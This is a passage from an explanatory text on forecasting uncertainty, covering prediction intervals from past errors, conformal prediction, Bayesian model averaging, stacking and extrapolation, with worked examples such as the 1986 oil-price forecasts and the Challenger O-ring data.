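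Fox and Weisberg advise against methods such as least trimmed squares unless the analyst trusts the model, because the fits can't be used to diagnose misspecification. They also plot the final weights from their Huber fit, which is a useful habit for forecasters. In a series like this one, low weights scattered across all dates would suggest occasional outliers, while low weights on nearly all the latest observations would be a reason to doubt the line.

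## Prediction intervals built from past errors

A forecaster can build a prediction interval from the errors of earlier forecasts instead of assuming a distribution for them. Those errors include the effects of anything the model got wrong, so the interval widens to allow for it. Even if the model is badly misspecified, the interval can contain the outcome as often as intended on average, provided that the next case resembles the earlier ones.

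### The residual bootstrap

The residual bootstrap puts the residuals in place of the normal distribution. For a forecast at $x_0$ it works as follows:

1. Fit the line and save the residuals.
2. Build an artificial dataset by keeping the predictor values and adding a randomly chosen residual to each fitted value.
3. Fit a new line to the artificial data and record its forecast at $x_0$.
4. Build an artificial outcome at $x_0$ from the original line plus another random residual, and record how far it lies from the forecast in step 3.
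5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times, and add the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded gaps to the original forecast.

Skewness in the residuals carries over into the interval. Lam and Veall studied bootstrap intervals as an alternative to the standard formula.

Every artificial dataset comes from the fitted line, so none contains a curve that the line missed. The method also uses the same mixture of residuals at every predictor value, as if the spread were constant. Berk and colleagues reject it for these reasons and prefer to resample whole observations, each $x$ with its own $y$, which preserves any curve. Resampling this way improves the standard errors of the line but, like the sandwich formula, hardly changes a prediction interval.

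In the $x^2$ example with noise of 0.05 and a large sample, the bootstrap interval runs from 0.150 below the line to 0.186 above it. These limits are percentiles of the actual gaps between the outcomes and the line, so the interval contains 95% of outcomes on average, even though the line is wrong. But it contains only 65% of outcomes at the ends of the range of $x$ and 91% in the middle.

### A calibrated multiplier

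Berk and colleagues keep the textbook interval but replace the multiplier $t$ with a number $K$ taken from the data. They calculate the interval at each observed predictor value and adjust $K$ until 95% of the observed outcomes lie inside their intervals. They then use the same $K$ for the forecast at $x_0$. If past and future observations are independent draws from one population, average coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, whatever the shape of the relationship or the errors.

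In the $x^2$ example, $K$ is about 1.89 instead of 1.96. The smaller value removes the slight excess in average coverage by narrowing the interval everywhere, including at the ends of the range, where it was already too narrow.

The method uses the same observations to fit the line and to choose $K$, and a fitted line is closer to its own data than to new data. This matters little with two coefficients and 50 observations. But if an analyst fits 25 coefficients to 50 observations, and the model is correct with normal errors, the calibrated $K$ is about 1.13. The interval then contains only about 74% of new outcomes, whereas the textbook interval would contain 95%. Berk and colleagues suggest leaving out random portions of the data when fitting and choosing $K$ on those portions.

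### Errors from a rolling window

For data collected over time, a forecaster can go back and make the forecasts that the model would have made. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, trace this idea to Williams and Goodman (1971) and describe it as follows:

1. Fit the model to the first 30 observations, forecast the next one, and record the actual value minus the forecast.
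2. Move the window forward by one observation and repeat until the data run out. A series of 120 observations gives 90 one-step errors.
3. Forecast the future from the latest 30 observations.
4. Sort the 90 errors. For an 80% interval, add the 10th smallest and the 82nd smallest to the forecast.

Each recorded error contains noise, estimation error and any error caused by a wrong functional form. Because the errors keep their signs, a model that usually forecasts too low produces mostly positive errors, which move the whole interval up.

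Lee and Scholtes prove that average coverage approaches the nominal level for any forecasting method, including human judgement, if the series is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time and can be learned from one long record. The window of data used to fit the model must also keep a fixed length. If it grew, the early errors would come from poorly estimated models and would be too large to represent the current model's errors.

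They tested the method on simulated series and compared it with the model's own 80% interval, which assumes normal errors. In the first experiments the forecaster fitted the right type of model, but the errors were normal, exponential or a mixture of two normal distributions. For each setting they simulated 1,000 series of 120 observations and checked every interval against 1,000 possible futures. In further experiments the errors were normal but the model was wrong. The table shows some of these, where the true process was either a random walk or a series that keeps 85% of its previous value at each step.

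| Fault in the model-based interval | Steps ahead | Model-based coverage | Empirical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 79% | 78% |
| None | 10 | 74% | 73% |
| Errors are exponential, not normal | 1 | 89% | 78% |
| Forecast too high by one noise standard deviation | 1 | 59% | 78% |
| Same | 10 | 69% | 74% |
| Random walk fitted to a series that returns to its average | 10 | 92% | 76% |
| Series that returns to its average fitted to a random walk | 10 | 67% | 71% |

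Coverage is 89% because every miss is above the interval, as in the earlier example with exponential errors. A normal 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the forecast, and only 10% of these errors exceed that. The 59% coverage is also close to what theory predicts, since a normal 80% interval whose centre is off by one standard deviation covers 60% of outcomes. The empirical method restores almost all of the lost coverage by moving the interval back.

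The empirical intervals were still slightly too narrow throughout, especially at ten steps. Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of percentiles. If 90 past errors and the new one are equally likely to fall in any order, the new one lies between the 10th and 82nd smallest past errors with probability 72/91, or 79.1%. The rest comes from estimating percentiles from a small number of correlated errors.

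Lee and Scholtes also checked how often a forecaster would choose the wrong model. The Akaike information criterion, a standard selection method, picked the right number of past values in 72% of samples in one experiment and 53% in another. Using the wrong number did little harm, and one-step coverage was about 78% for both kinds of interval in both experiments. Confusing a random walk with a series that returns to its average did much more harm, and a standard test at the 5% level failed to distinguish the two in about 70% of samples.

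Economists have long disagreed about which of those two models describes real exchange rates, so Lee and Scholtes tested the methods on data for nine of these rates. One month ahead, the methods performed similarly. With a model that assumes a return to the average, the model-based 80% intervals covered 76% to 83% of outcomes and the empirical ones 76% to 84%. At longer horizons, the coverage of the model-based intervals depended heavily on the model and the country, while the coverage of the empirical intervals varied much less.

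Lee and Scholtes estimate that the method needs about 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead. It also wastes data, because the forecast uses only the latest 30. A longer window would improve the forecast but leave fewer errors for estimating the percentiles. The interval also has the same width in calm and turbulent periods, which Lee and Scholtes call its major limitation.

### Split conformal prediction

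The methods so far guarantee their average coverage only as the sample grows. Split conformal prediction guarantees it at any sample size, if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. To make a 95% interval:

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of $m$ observations.
2. Fit any model to the training set.
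3. Calculate the absolute error of its forecast for each calibration observation.
4. Let $q$ be the $k$th smallest of these errors, where $k$ is $0.95(m+1)$ rounded up.
5. Report the forecast at $x_0$ plus or minus $q$.

The proof takes only a few lines. The model was fitted without the calibration observations or the new one, so it treats them all alike. If these $m+1$ observations are exchangeable, so are their absolute errors. Leaving aside ties, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $m+1$. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when that rank is $k$ or lower, so

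$$P(\text{interval contains the outcome}) = \frac{k}{m+1} \ge 0.95.$$

With 99 calibration errors, $q$ is the 95th smallest and coverage is exactly 95%. This result does not depend on the model being right. A bad model produces large calibration errors and therefore a wide interval.

The 1 in $m+1$ counts the new observation, and leaving it out noticeably lowers coverage in small samples. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of a 90% interval built from ten errors. The ordinary 90th percentile is the ninth smallest error, which covers only 9/11, or 82%, of new outcomes. The conformal rule uses the tenth, which covers 91%.

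The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases, but a forecaster normally has one calibration set and keeps using it. With 99 independent calibration errors, the long-run coverage of an interval built from one set varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the original version of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s. This version sets no data aside. For every candidate outcome $y$, the forecaster adds the point $(x_0, y)$ to the data, refits the model, and keeps $y$ in the prediction set unless its error is among the largest 5%. This uses the data more fully but requires a great deal of refitting. The paper also shows that any method that guarantees average coverage for every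 exchangeable distribution is a form of conformal prediction.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Intervals with a constant half-width suit data with a constant spread. In the earlier example, half the outcomes scatter around a correct line with a standard deviation of 1 and half with a standard deviation of 3. Split conformal prediction gives a half-width of about 4.9, which covers nearly all of the first group and 90% of the second.

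Quantile regression lets the width vary by fitting the ends of the interval directly. To estimate the percentile at level $\gamma$, it chooses the line $t(x)$ that minimises the total pinball loss:

$$L_\gamma(t, y) = \begin{cases} \gamma\,(y - t) & \text{if } y \ge t, \\ (1-\gamma)\,(t - y) & \text{if } y < t. \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma = 0.975$, an outcome above the line adds 39 times as much to the loss per unit of distance as one below it. The total loss is therefore smallest when about 39 times as many outcomes lie below the line as above it. A second line with $\gamma = 0.025$ gives the lower end of the interval.

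In a finite sample these lines can easily enclose too few new outcomes. Romano, Patterson and Candès added a conformal correction in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). Each calibration observation gets the score

$$\max\{\text{lower end} - y,\;\; y - \text{upper end}\},$$

which is positive if the outcome lies outside the fitted interval and negative if it lies inside. The forecaster takes the $k$th smallest score, with $k$ as before, and moves both ends outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative. The same proof guarantees average coverage. In the example with two groups, if the forecaster knows which group a case belongs to, the half-widths approach 1.96 and 5.88, and each group has 95% coverage.

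This depends on the quantile lines having the right shape. If a forecaster fits straight quantile lines in the $x^2$ example with noise of 0.05, the lines are parallel because the example is symmetric, and in large samples they coincide with the ends of the bootstrap interval. Coverage is again 65% at the ends of the range and 91% in the middle. Adding an $x^2$ term to each quantile regression would bring coverage to 95% throughout.

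### Why nobody can guarantee conditional coverage

The textbook interval has 95% coverage at every predictor value if the normal linear model is correct. No useful method can guarantee that coverage at every value without assumptions about the distribution, a known result for which Tibshirani and colleagues give a new proof.

If the predictor is continuous, like temperature, past data almost certainly contain no observation at exactly $x_0$. Suppose a second data-generating process is identical to the first except at exactly $x_0$, where outcomes are spread evenly between minus one million and plus one million. A method that guarantees 95% coverage everywhere has to cover 95% of outcomes at $x_0$ under the second process, so its intervals there must have an average length of at least 1.9 million. Past data have the same distribution under both processes, so the intervals have the same average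 length under the first. The same argument works with any number in place of one million, so the average length has to be infinite.

If outcomes can only lie in a limited range, such as 0 to 100, the average interval length must be at least 95. A forecaster could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting the whole range 95% of the time and an empty interval otherwise.

The second process is bizarre, and most forecasters would willingly assume that outcomes at 20 degrees resemble those at 19.9 and 20.1. Under that kind of assumption, a flexible model can come close to 95% coverage at every predictor value in a large sample. The theorem only rules out guaranteeing this coverage without such an assumption. It also does not apply to a predictor with only a few possible values, because the forecaster can calibrate separately for each one. A 95% interval then needs at least 19 calibration errors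 per value. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for guarantees between average coverage and coverage at every predictor value that are achievable without assumptions about the distribution.

### When the new predictor values are different

Average coverage depends on how often each predictor value occurs, so it can fall below its target when those frequencies change. Suppose the two groups in the earlier example are calm and turbulent conditions. They are equally common in the calibration data, but 90% of future cases will be turbulent. Intervals with a half-width of 4.9 will then cover about 91% of outcomes instead of 95%.

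Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It weights each calibration error by the frequency of its predictor value in future cases divided by that value's frequency in the calibration data. Here the weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for turbulent cases and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for calm ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the method with a similar pair of groups. The forecaster sorts the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights until the sum reaches 95% of the total. The error at that point is the interval's half-width. The total also includes the new case's weight, assigned to an infinitely large error, which corresponds to the 1 in $m+1$. In the example the half-width rises to about 5.7, and average coverage returns to 95%.

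The correction assumes that only the predictor values have changed and that outcomes still depend on them in the same way. The forecaster also has to know or estimate the weights, and every future predictor value must be one that could have occurred in the calibration data. For a forecast at $x = 2$ from data between 0 and 1, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. A forecast at a value that is merely rare has a large weight, and once this exceeds 5% of the total, the 95% interval becomes infinite because the data contain too few comparable cases to support a finite one.

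Weighting also reduces the effective number of errors. A common rule of thumb, discussed in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024), estimates this number as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this rule, 1,000 errors in the example are equivalent to about 610 unweighted ones, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. Pournaderi shows that the average squared weight determines how fast this variation shrinks as the calibration set grows. If that average is infinite, because a few predictor values are vastly more common in future cases than in past ones, the usual rate no longer applies. In one class of such shifts, where the weights have a power-law tail with index 1.5, halving the error in coverage takes about eight times as much data instead of four times.

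### Time series and structural change

Observations in a time series are generally not exchangeable, because neighbouring values resemble each other, but conformal intervals often work well on them anyway. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) explain this by bounding the loss of coverage. The bound depends on a "switch coefficient", which measures how far the dependence between observations departs from exchangeability.

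This limit is uninformative for some simple series. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* gives the example of a series where each value is half the previous one plus the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1. The latest value encodes every past toss, like the digits of a binary number, so the switch coefficient stays at its maximum, but the effect of any one toss halves at every step. The study measures dependence through such effects and proves that average coverage approaches the nominal level for this series and for others whose correlations fade very slowly. In its simulations, the coverage of 90% intervals from conformalized quantile regression stayed within one percentage point of 90% for four kinds of series.

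Those simulations used a correctly specified quantile model, but the theory also covers misspecified ones. As the sample grows, the conformal interval approaches the wrong model's interval, with both ends moved by whatever constant makes average coverage correct, so its shape remains wrong. For linear quantile regression with an intercept, the constant is normally zero in the limit, as it was for the straight quantile lines in the $x^2$ example. Calibration then corrects only errors caused by limited data.

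These results apply to stationary series and a single split into training and calibration data. If a structural change shifts the whole relationship after calibration, as in the earlier example, a conformal interval does no better than the textbook one. Rolling errors eventually reflect a shift, but slowly. The upper end of Lee and Scholtes's 80% interval is the ninth largest of 90 errors, so if the forecasts did not adapt, the upper end would move to the new level only after about nine new outcomes.

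### Rare events

A 99.9% split conformal interval needs at least 999 calibration errors to be finite. With fewer, the required quantile lies above the largest error in the set, so the interval must be infinitely wide to keep its coverage guarantee. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives the general condition that, with $m$ calibration errors, the permitted miss rate must be at least $1/(m+1)$. The residual bootstrap produces a finite interval from 100 residuals, but only because it treats errors much larger than the largest residual as impossible.

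With exactly 999 errors, the half-width is the largest of them, which varies widely between calibration sets when tails are heavy. Suppose the model is right and the errors follow a standard t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose standard deviation is 1.73. The correct half-width is 12.9, and the middle half of calibration sets give half-widths between 11.6 and 19.6. Average coverage is 99.9%, as intended, but about 37% of forecasters would have an interval that covers less than that, and they would need thousands of further outcomes to find out.

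Quantile regression also has difficulty at high coverage levels. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, derive an upper limit on how far the length of a conformalized interval can be from the ideal, assuming that the quantile model is correct. One term in this limit is proportional to $1/(\alpha^2 n)$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate and $n$ is the size of the training set. Going from a 95% interval to a 99.5% one multiplies this term by 100, so the training set would have to be 100 times as large to keep the term unchanged.

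The alternative is to assume a shape for the tail. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche et al., 2025) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold, to the calibration errors and extrapolates from it. This gives a finite interval from fewer errors, but the coverage is correct only in large samples and only if the assumptions about the tail hold. Suppose a forecaster has 200 errors and extrapolates with a power law from the tenth largest, which about 5% of errors exceed. The 99.9% half-width is then 3.7 times that error if the tail index is 3 and 2.2 times if it is 5, and ten errors are too few to tell which index is right.

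## Forecasting with several models

A prediction interval calculated from one model doesn't account for uncertainty about the model itself. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) recommends keeping every plausible model, giving each a weight and combining their forecasts. Chatfield also suggests this approach.

Prediction intervals built from past forecast errors also allow for a wrong model, but only for faults that have already caused errors. Using several models can widen the interval for conditions that have never occurred, if their forecasts for those conditions differ.

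### The variance of a mixture

Suppose that model $i$ has weight $w_i$ and that its forecast has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The weights add up to 1. A draw from the mixture takes two steps: pick a model at random according to the weights, then draw an outcome from that model's forecast. The mean of the mixture is $\mu = \sum w_i \mu_i$, and its variance is

$$\underbrace{\sum w_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\sum w_i (\mu_i - \mu)^2}_{\text{between models}}.$$

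Suppose one model forecasts 10 and another forecasts 14, each with a standard deviation of 2 and a weight of one half. The variance within models is 4 and the variance between them is also 4, so the mixture of the two forecasts has a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.83. A forecaster who used only the first model would give a 95% interval from 6.1 to 13.9, which would contain 48% of outcomes if the second model were right. The mixture's 95% interval runs from 6.7 to 17.3 and contains 95% of outcomes whichever model is right.

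Averaging can also improve the point forecast, because the models' errors partly cancel when they go in opposite directions. In the published discussion of Draper's paper, David Madigan reports that in most of the datasets his group had analysed, averaging predicted new data better than any single model an analyst might reasonably have chosen.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging sets the weights by the rules of probability:

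1. List the models and give each a prior probability, often the same for all.
2. Fit each model and work out its forecast distribution.
3. Calculate how probable each model made the observed data, averaging over the plausible values of its parameters.
4. Multiply this by the prior probability, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Average the forecast distributions with these weights.

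Step 3 can be hard to calculate exactly. A common approximation for large samples is

$$w_i \propto (\text{prior probability}) \times \exp\!\left(\ell_i - \tfrac{k_i}{2}\log n\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the highest log-likelihood that model $i$ can reach, $k_i$ is its number of parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. The second term in the exponent penalises extra parameters.

In the $x^2$ example with 50 points and noise of 0.3, adding the squared term typically raises the log-likelihood by about 1.7, but the penalty for the extra term is about 2.0. If the two models start with equal probabilities, the straight line gets a weight of about 57% and the curve gets 43%. At $x = 2$, the line's interval ends at 2.61, far below the true average of 4. The mixture's 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 6.0, and more than half of its variance comes from the difference between the two models'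 predictions.

With so little data, the weights depend on details of the method. Draper's approximation has a smaller penalty and would give the curve a weight of 65% instead of 43%. Several of the paper's discussants preferred the usual version.

As data accumulate, differences in log-likelihood grow in proportion to $n$, while the penalty grows only with $\log n$. The curve's weight typically reaches about 97% with 200 points and is practically 100% with 5,000. This is the right result here because the curve is the true model. But if every model on the list is wrong, usually almost all the weight still goes to the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The interval then no longer includes the variance between models, even though the remaining model is wrong. In the discussion, David Spiegelhalter suggested using a finer list of models as the sample grows.

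### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as accurate as possible:

1. Divide the data into, say, ten parts. Leave out one part, fit every model to the rest, and record the probability density that each model gives to each left-out outcome. Repeat for every part.
2. For any set of weights, calculate the score of the mixture,
$$\sum_i \log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_i),$$
where $p_k(y_i)$ is the density that model $k$ gave to outcome $y_i$ when that outcome was left out.
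3. Find the weights with the highest score, with none negative and a total of 1.
4. Refit every model to all the data and combine the forecasts with those weights.

Bayesian averaging and stacking can give very different forecasts. Suppose half of all outcomes come from a normal distribution centred on −2 and half from one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. One model uses the first distribution to forecast every outcome, and the other uses the second. After 100 outcomes, Bayesian averaging gives one model more than 99% of the weight in about 96% of samples. Chance determines which model that is, and its 95% interval contains only 49% of outcomes. Stacking gives each model about half the weight, so the combined forecast is close to the true distribution.

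Bayesian averaging fails here because it assumes that one of the two models produced all the data, and neither did. If the true model is on the list, Bayesian averaging and stacking make nearly the same forecasts in large samples. Bayesian averaging often forecasts better in small samples, where stacking's weights can be noisy. The case for stacking is strongest when no model on the list is true but a mixture of them comes close.

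### The 1986 oil price

Draper's main example is the oil-price study that Chatfield summarises, although Draper's calculations are for the 1986 price, not the 1990 price. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast oil prices up to 2020. They used ten econometric models and twelve scenarios for conditions such as demand and economic growth. Under the main scenario, the ten forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% interval of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Using ten models did not prevent the error, because all of them used the same assumptions about the future.

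Draper then recalculated the forecast using all twelve scenarios. The main scenario got a probability of 32% and each of the others 4% or 8%. The group had not estimated how far prices would scatter around each model's forecast, so Draper assumed a standard deviation of 25% of the forecast.

| | Main scenario, ten models | All scenarios, with scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | $39 | $46 |
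| 90% interval | $27 to $51 | $20 to $92 |
| 1st percentile | not given | $14 |

The variance of the wider forecast was 895. Differences between scenarios contributed 354, differences between models 363, and the assumed scatter 178.

The actual price was still below the 1st percentile. Draper calls it unlikely but "by no means out of the question", and argues that companies and governments would have hedged more if they had seen the wider interval. This is a fair defence of wider intervals, but most of the extra width was toward higher prices, away from the actual price. One scenario, in which OPEC production fell and consumers hardly cut their demand, had an average forecast of $121 and accounts for over 60% of the variance between scenarios. Even the most optimistic scenario averaged $29, more than twice the actual price, so no choice of scenario weights could have brought the average forecast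 below $29.

### When averaging favours the wrong models

Bayesian averaging can also go wrong when a model on the list gives the correct average of $y$ for each $x$ and only the assumption about the noise is false. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this in simulations in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In the simplest one, they tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they drew $x$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to normal noise around zero. On tails, they set both $x$ and $y$ to zero.

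The true average is therefore zero everywhere, and about half the points lie exactly on it. The models were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with noise that does not vary with $x$. The simplest, a flat line, can match the true average exactly.

With 100 points, the averaged curve overfitted and forecast badly, even though the points lying exactly on the true line should have made that line easier to find. The same procedure worked very well when the noise really was constant.

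The problem arises because a mixture can have a shape that none of its members has. Each polynomial model on the list has the same spread at all values of $x$. But many complicated curves pass close to zero at $x = 0$ and differ elsewhere, so their mixture is narrow at $x = 0$ and wide elsewhere, like the data. The mixture therefore gives the data a high probability density, which raises the weight of the complicated curves even though their average is a poor point forecast. Grünwald and van Ommen consider ordinary Bayesian updating fine if only the logarithmic score (the log of the density given to each outcome) matters.

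In the main experiments, the outcome depended on four predictors out of a possible 50 or 100. As the sample grew, Bayesian averaging at first put its weight on models with more and more predictors. It recovered only in very large samples, and needed far more data with 100 predictors than with 50. Cross-validation and two standard selection criteria also had serious problems.

Their remedy is to make the data count for less:

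$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}.$$

The exponent $\eta$ is called the learning rate. Ordinary Bayesian updating uses $\eta = 1$, and at $\eta = 0$ the data have no effect. At $\eta = 0.4$, 100 observations have about as much influence as 40 normally would.

SafeBayes chooses the learning rate by testing a range of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and forecasts each observation from the earlier ones. It scores the parameter settings individually and averages their scores, so a rate doesn't score better just because a mixture of settings fits better than the individual settings. It then picks the rate with the best total score. In the polynomial example, this rate was about 0.4, and the overfitting disappeared. In the main experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating when the model was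 correct and far better when it was not.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setup as "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to learn whether real data cause similar trouble. Their evidence comes from simulations rather than a proof. A forecaster who noticed the unequal noise could model it directly, which would remove the misspecification.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, apply the idea behind stacking within a single model. They treat each setting $\theta$ of the parameters as a model in its own right and look for the best distribution of weight, $Q$, over all the settings. Ordinary Bayesian updating chooses the $Q$ that minimises

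$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \int \log p_\theta(y_i)\, dQ(\theta) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n},$$

where $\Pi$ is the prior and the last term penalises weights that are far from it. The new method replaces the first term with

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \int p_\theta(y_i)\, dQ(\theta).$$

The new method differs from ordinary updating only in taking the logarithm after averaging instead of before, so it scores the mixture as a whole. With plenty of data, ordinary updating puts all its weight on the best single setting, whereas the new method does so only if no mixture forecasts better. The new method also works with other scoring rules.

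McLatchie and colleagues illustrate three kinds of misspecification using a linear regression with two coefficients and 500 simulated observations. With heavy-tailed noise, from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the coefficients keep their meaning, and both the new method and a conventional one estimate them reasonably well. They call this misspecification trivial, which they define to mean that no mixture beats the best single setting. Heavy tails fit that definition only loosely, because a mixture of different lines gives a more spread-out forecast than any single line and can partly make up for noise that is larger than the model assumes.

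In another simulation, one coefficient was 2 for about half the observations and −2 for the rest. An equal mixture of two lines describes such data exactly, which no single line can do. As the sample grows, the new method's forecasts approach the true distribution, while the conventional method converges to a single line between the two.

When they combined this fault with heavy-tailed noise, no mixture of the model's lines could match the truth exactly. In that case, the new method approaches the best available mixture, which forecasts better than any single line but still differs from the truth, however much data there is. The method's intervals are guaranteed to approach their nominal coverage only if some mixture matches the truth.

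They also tested the method by predicting the redshift (how much an object's light has stretched) of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness and colour. At nominal levels above 90%, ordinary Bayesian intervals contained the true redshift for too few objects. The new method's coverage was much closer to nominal, even though there was no reason to think a mixture could match the truth exactly.

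The method's weights are harder to interpret than its forecasts. For 5,988 golf putts, it split its weight between two curves relating distance to success, which McLatchie and colleagues suggest may reflect two groups of golfers. But a mixture of two curves gives each putt the same probability as a single curve equal to their average, so the data would look the same if all the golfers were alike and the logistic curve had the wrong shape.

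The main practical obstacle is computation. The current algorithm needs careful tuning, and simple versions are infeasible for models with many parameters. The theory also assumes independent observations, so it does not cover most time series, although the method did well in one test on neighbouring house prices.

### Choosing the list

A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if every forecast is too high, the average is too. Models on the same list often share assumptions, such as normal errors or an unchanging environment, and when they do, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A forecaster could reserve some probability for an unlisted "other" model, but would have to decide how much to reserve and what that model predicts, and Draper says that this problem has no solution.

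The weights can also depend on how many versions of one idea are on the list. The statistician John Tukey objected to this, using a case where one model gives a wide interval and three give narrow ones. Adding nine more narrow models makes the averaged interval narrower, even if they are near-copies of the first three. Draper's answer is to drop the duplicates or make them share one model's prior probability. Tukey preferred to use the most cautious interval from any model that the data did not make unreasonable.

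David Cox, another discussant, doubted that weights were always worth having. A 1988 report on AIDS in England and Wales had shown forecasts from eleven models, with two pages on their strengths and weaknesses. Cox thought Bayesian probabilities might have given it "an air of bogus quantification". Showing the separate forecasts is more transparent, but a hospital deciding how many beds to provide must still combine them somehow. Explicit weights let others see and challenge how it combined them.

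### Weights and extrapolation

Averaging gives each model a weight based on how well it fits the existing data, which may have little to do with how well it extrapolates. Draper's other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed. The forecast temperature at launch was 31 °F, but none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53 °F. Draper averaged six models of how the probability of O-ring damage depended on temperature and other conditions.

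| Model | Weight | Average estimate of damage probability at 31 °F |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 28% | 0.97 |
| Logistic curve | 29% | 0.90 |
| Probit curve | 30% | 0.85 |
| Logistic, with leak-test pressure | 6% | 0.88 |
| Logistic, with squared temperature | 6% | 0.54 |
| No temperature effect | 0.5% | 0.05 |

The first five models are almost identical over the range of past launches. Averaging across the models widened the 90% interval for the damage probability from 0.5–1 under the logistic curve alone to 0.33–1, but either interval was reason enough not to launch.

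Michael Lavine pointed out that this extra uncertainty would not last. With enough flights above 53 °F, one formula would get all the weight and the interval at 31 °F would shrink to almost nothing, even though the shuttle would still never have flown in such cold. Stacking has the same weakness, because its left-out observations come from the same range. Weights would also help little with the four trend shapes Moss fitted to METR's data, because all four predicted left-out results about equally well.

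### Flexible models

Instead of listing possible shapes, a forecaster can use a model flexible enough to learn the shape from the data. Examples include high-degree polynomials, splines (curves made of short polynomial pieces), decision trees and neural networks. The expected squared error of a forecast is

$$\text{noise variance} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the fitted value}.$$

A more flexible model usually has less bias, because it can follow the true curve more closely. But its fitted values vary more from sample to sample, because the same data determine more parameters.

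This is often a good trade within the range of the data, but the variance can become very large outside it. The table gives typical half-widths of 95% prediction intervals in the $x^2$ example, with 50 points between 0 and 1.

| Polynomial | At $x = 0.5$ | At $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ±0.63 | ±0.78 |
| Quadratic | ±0.62 | ±2.59 |
| Cubic | ±0.62 | ±14 |
| Quartic | ±0.63 | ±84 |

In the middle of the data, the extra terms barely widen the forecast interval. But at $x = 2$, the cubic's interval is too wide to be useful, because it includes almost any plausible outcome.

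Other flexible models give narrower intervals outside the data only because they have a built-in rule for what happens there. With 5,000 points, a quadratic, a natural spline and a set of decision trees would all follow the curve closely between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$, the quadratic predicts about 4. The natural spline continues in a straight line from the edge of the data and predicts about 3. The decision trees repeat the last level they fitted and predict about 1. These are the same three continuations that no check on the data could tell apart, so choosing the software means choosing one of them.

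Aart de Vos, another of Draper's discussants, recommended letting the curve vary at random, so that the interval keeps widening with distance from the data. This represents uncertainty better than assuming a fixed shape, but the forecaster still has to decide how quickly the curve can change.

Knowledge from outside the data can narrow the range. In the Challenger case, engineers had good reason to think that cold made the rubber seals more likely to fail. Lavine assumed only that they were right and that failures were independent, without choosing a formula for how the probability changed with temperature. The best-fitting damage probability at 31 °F could then be anything from 0.33 to 1. The data could not narrow that range further, but the range was enough to show that the launch was dangerous.
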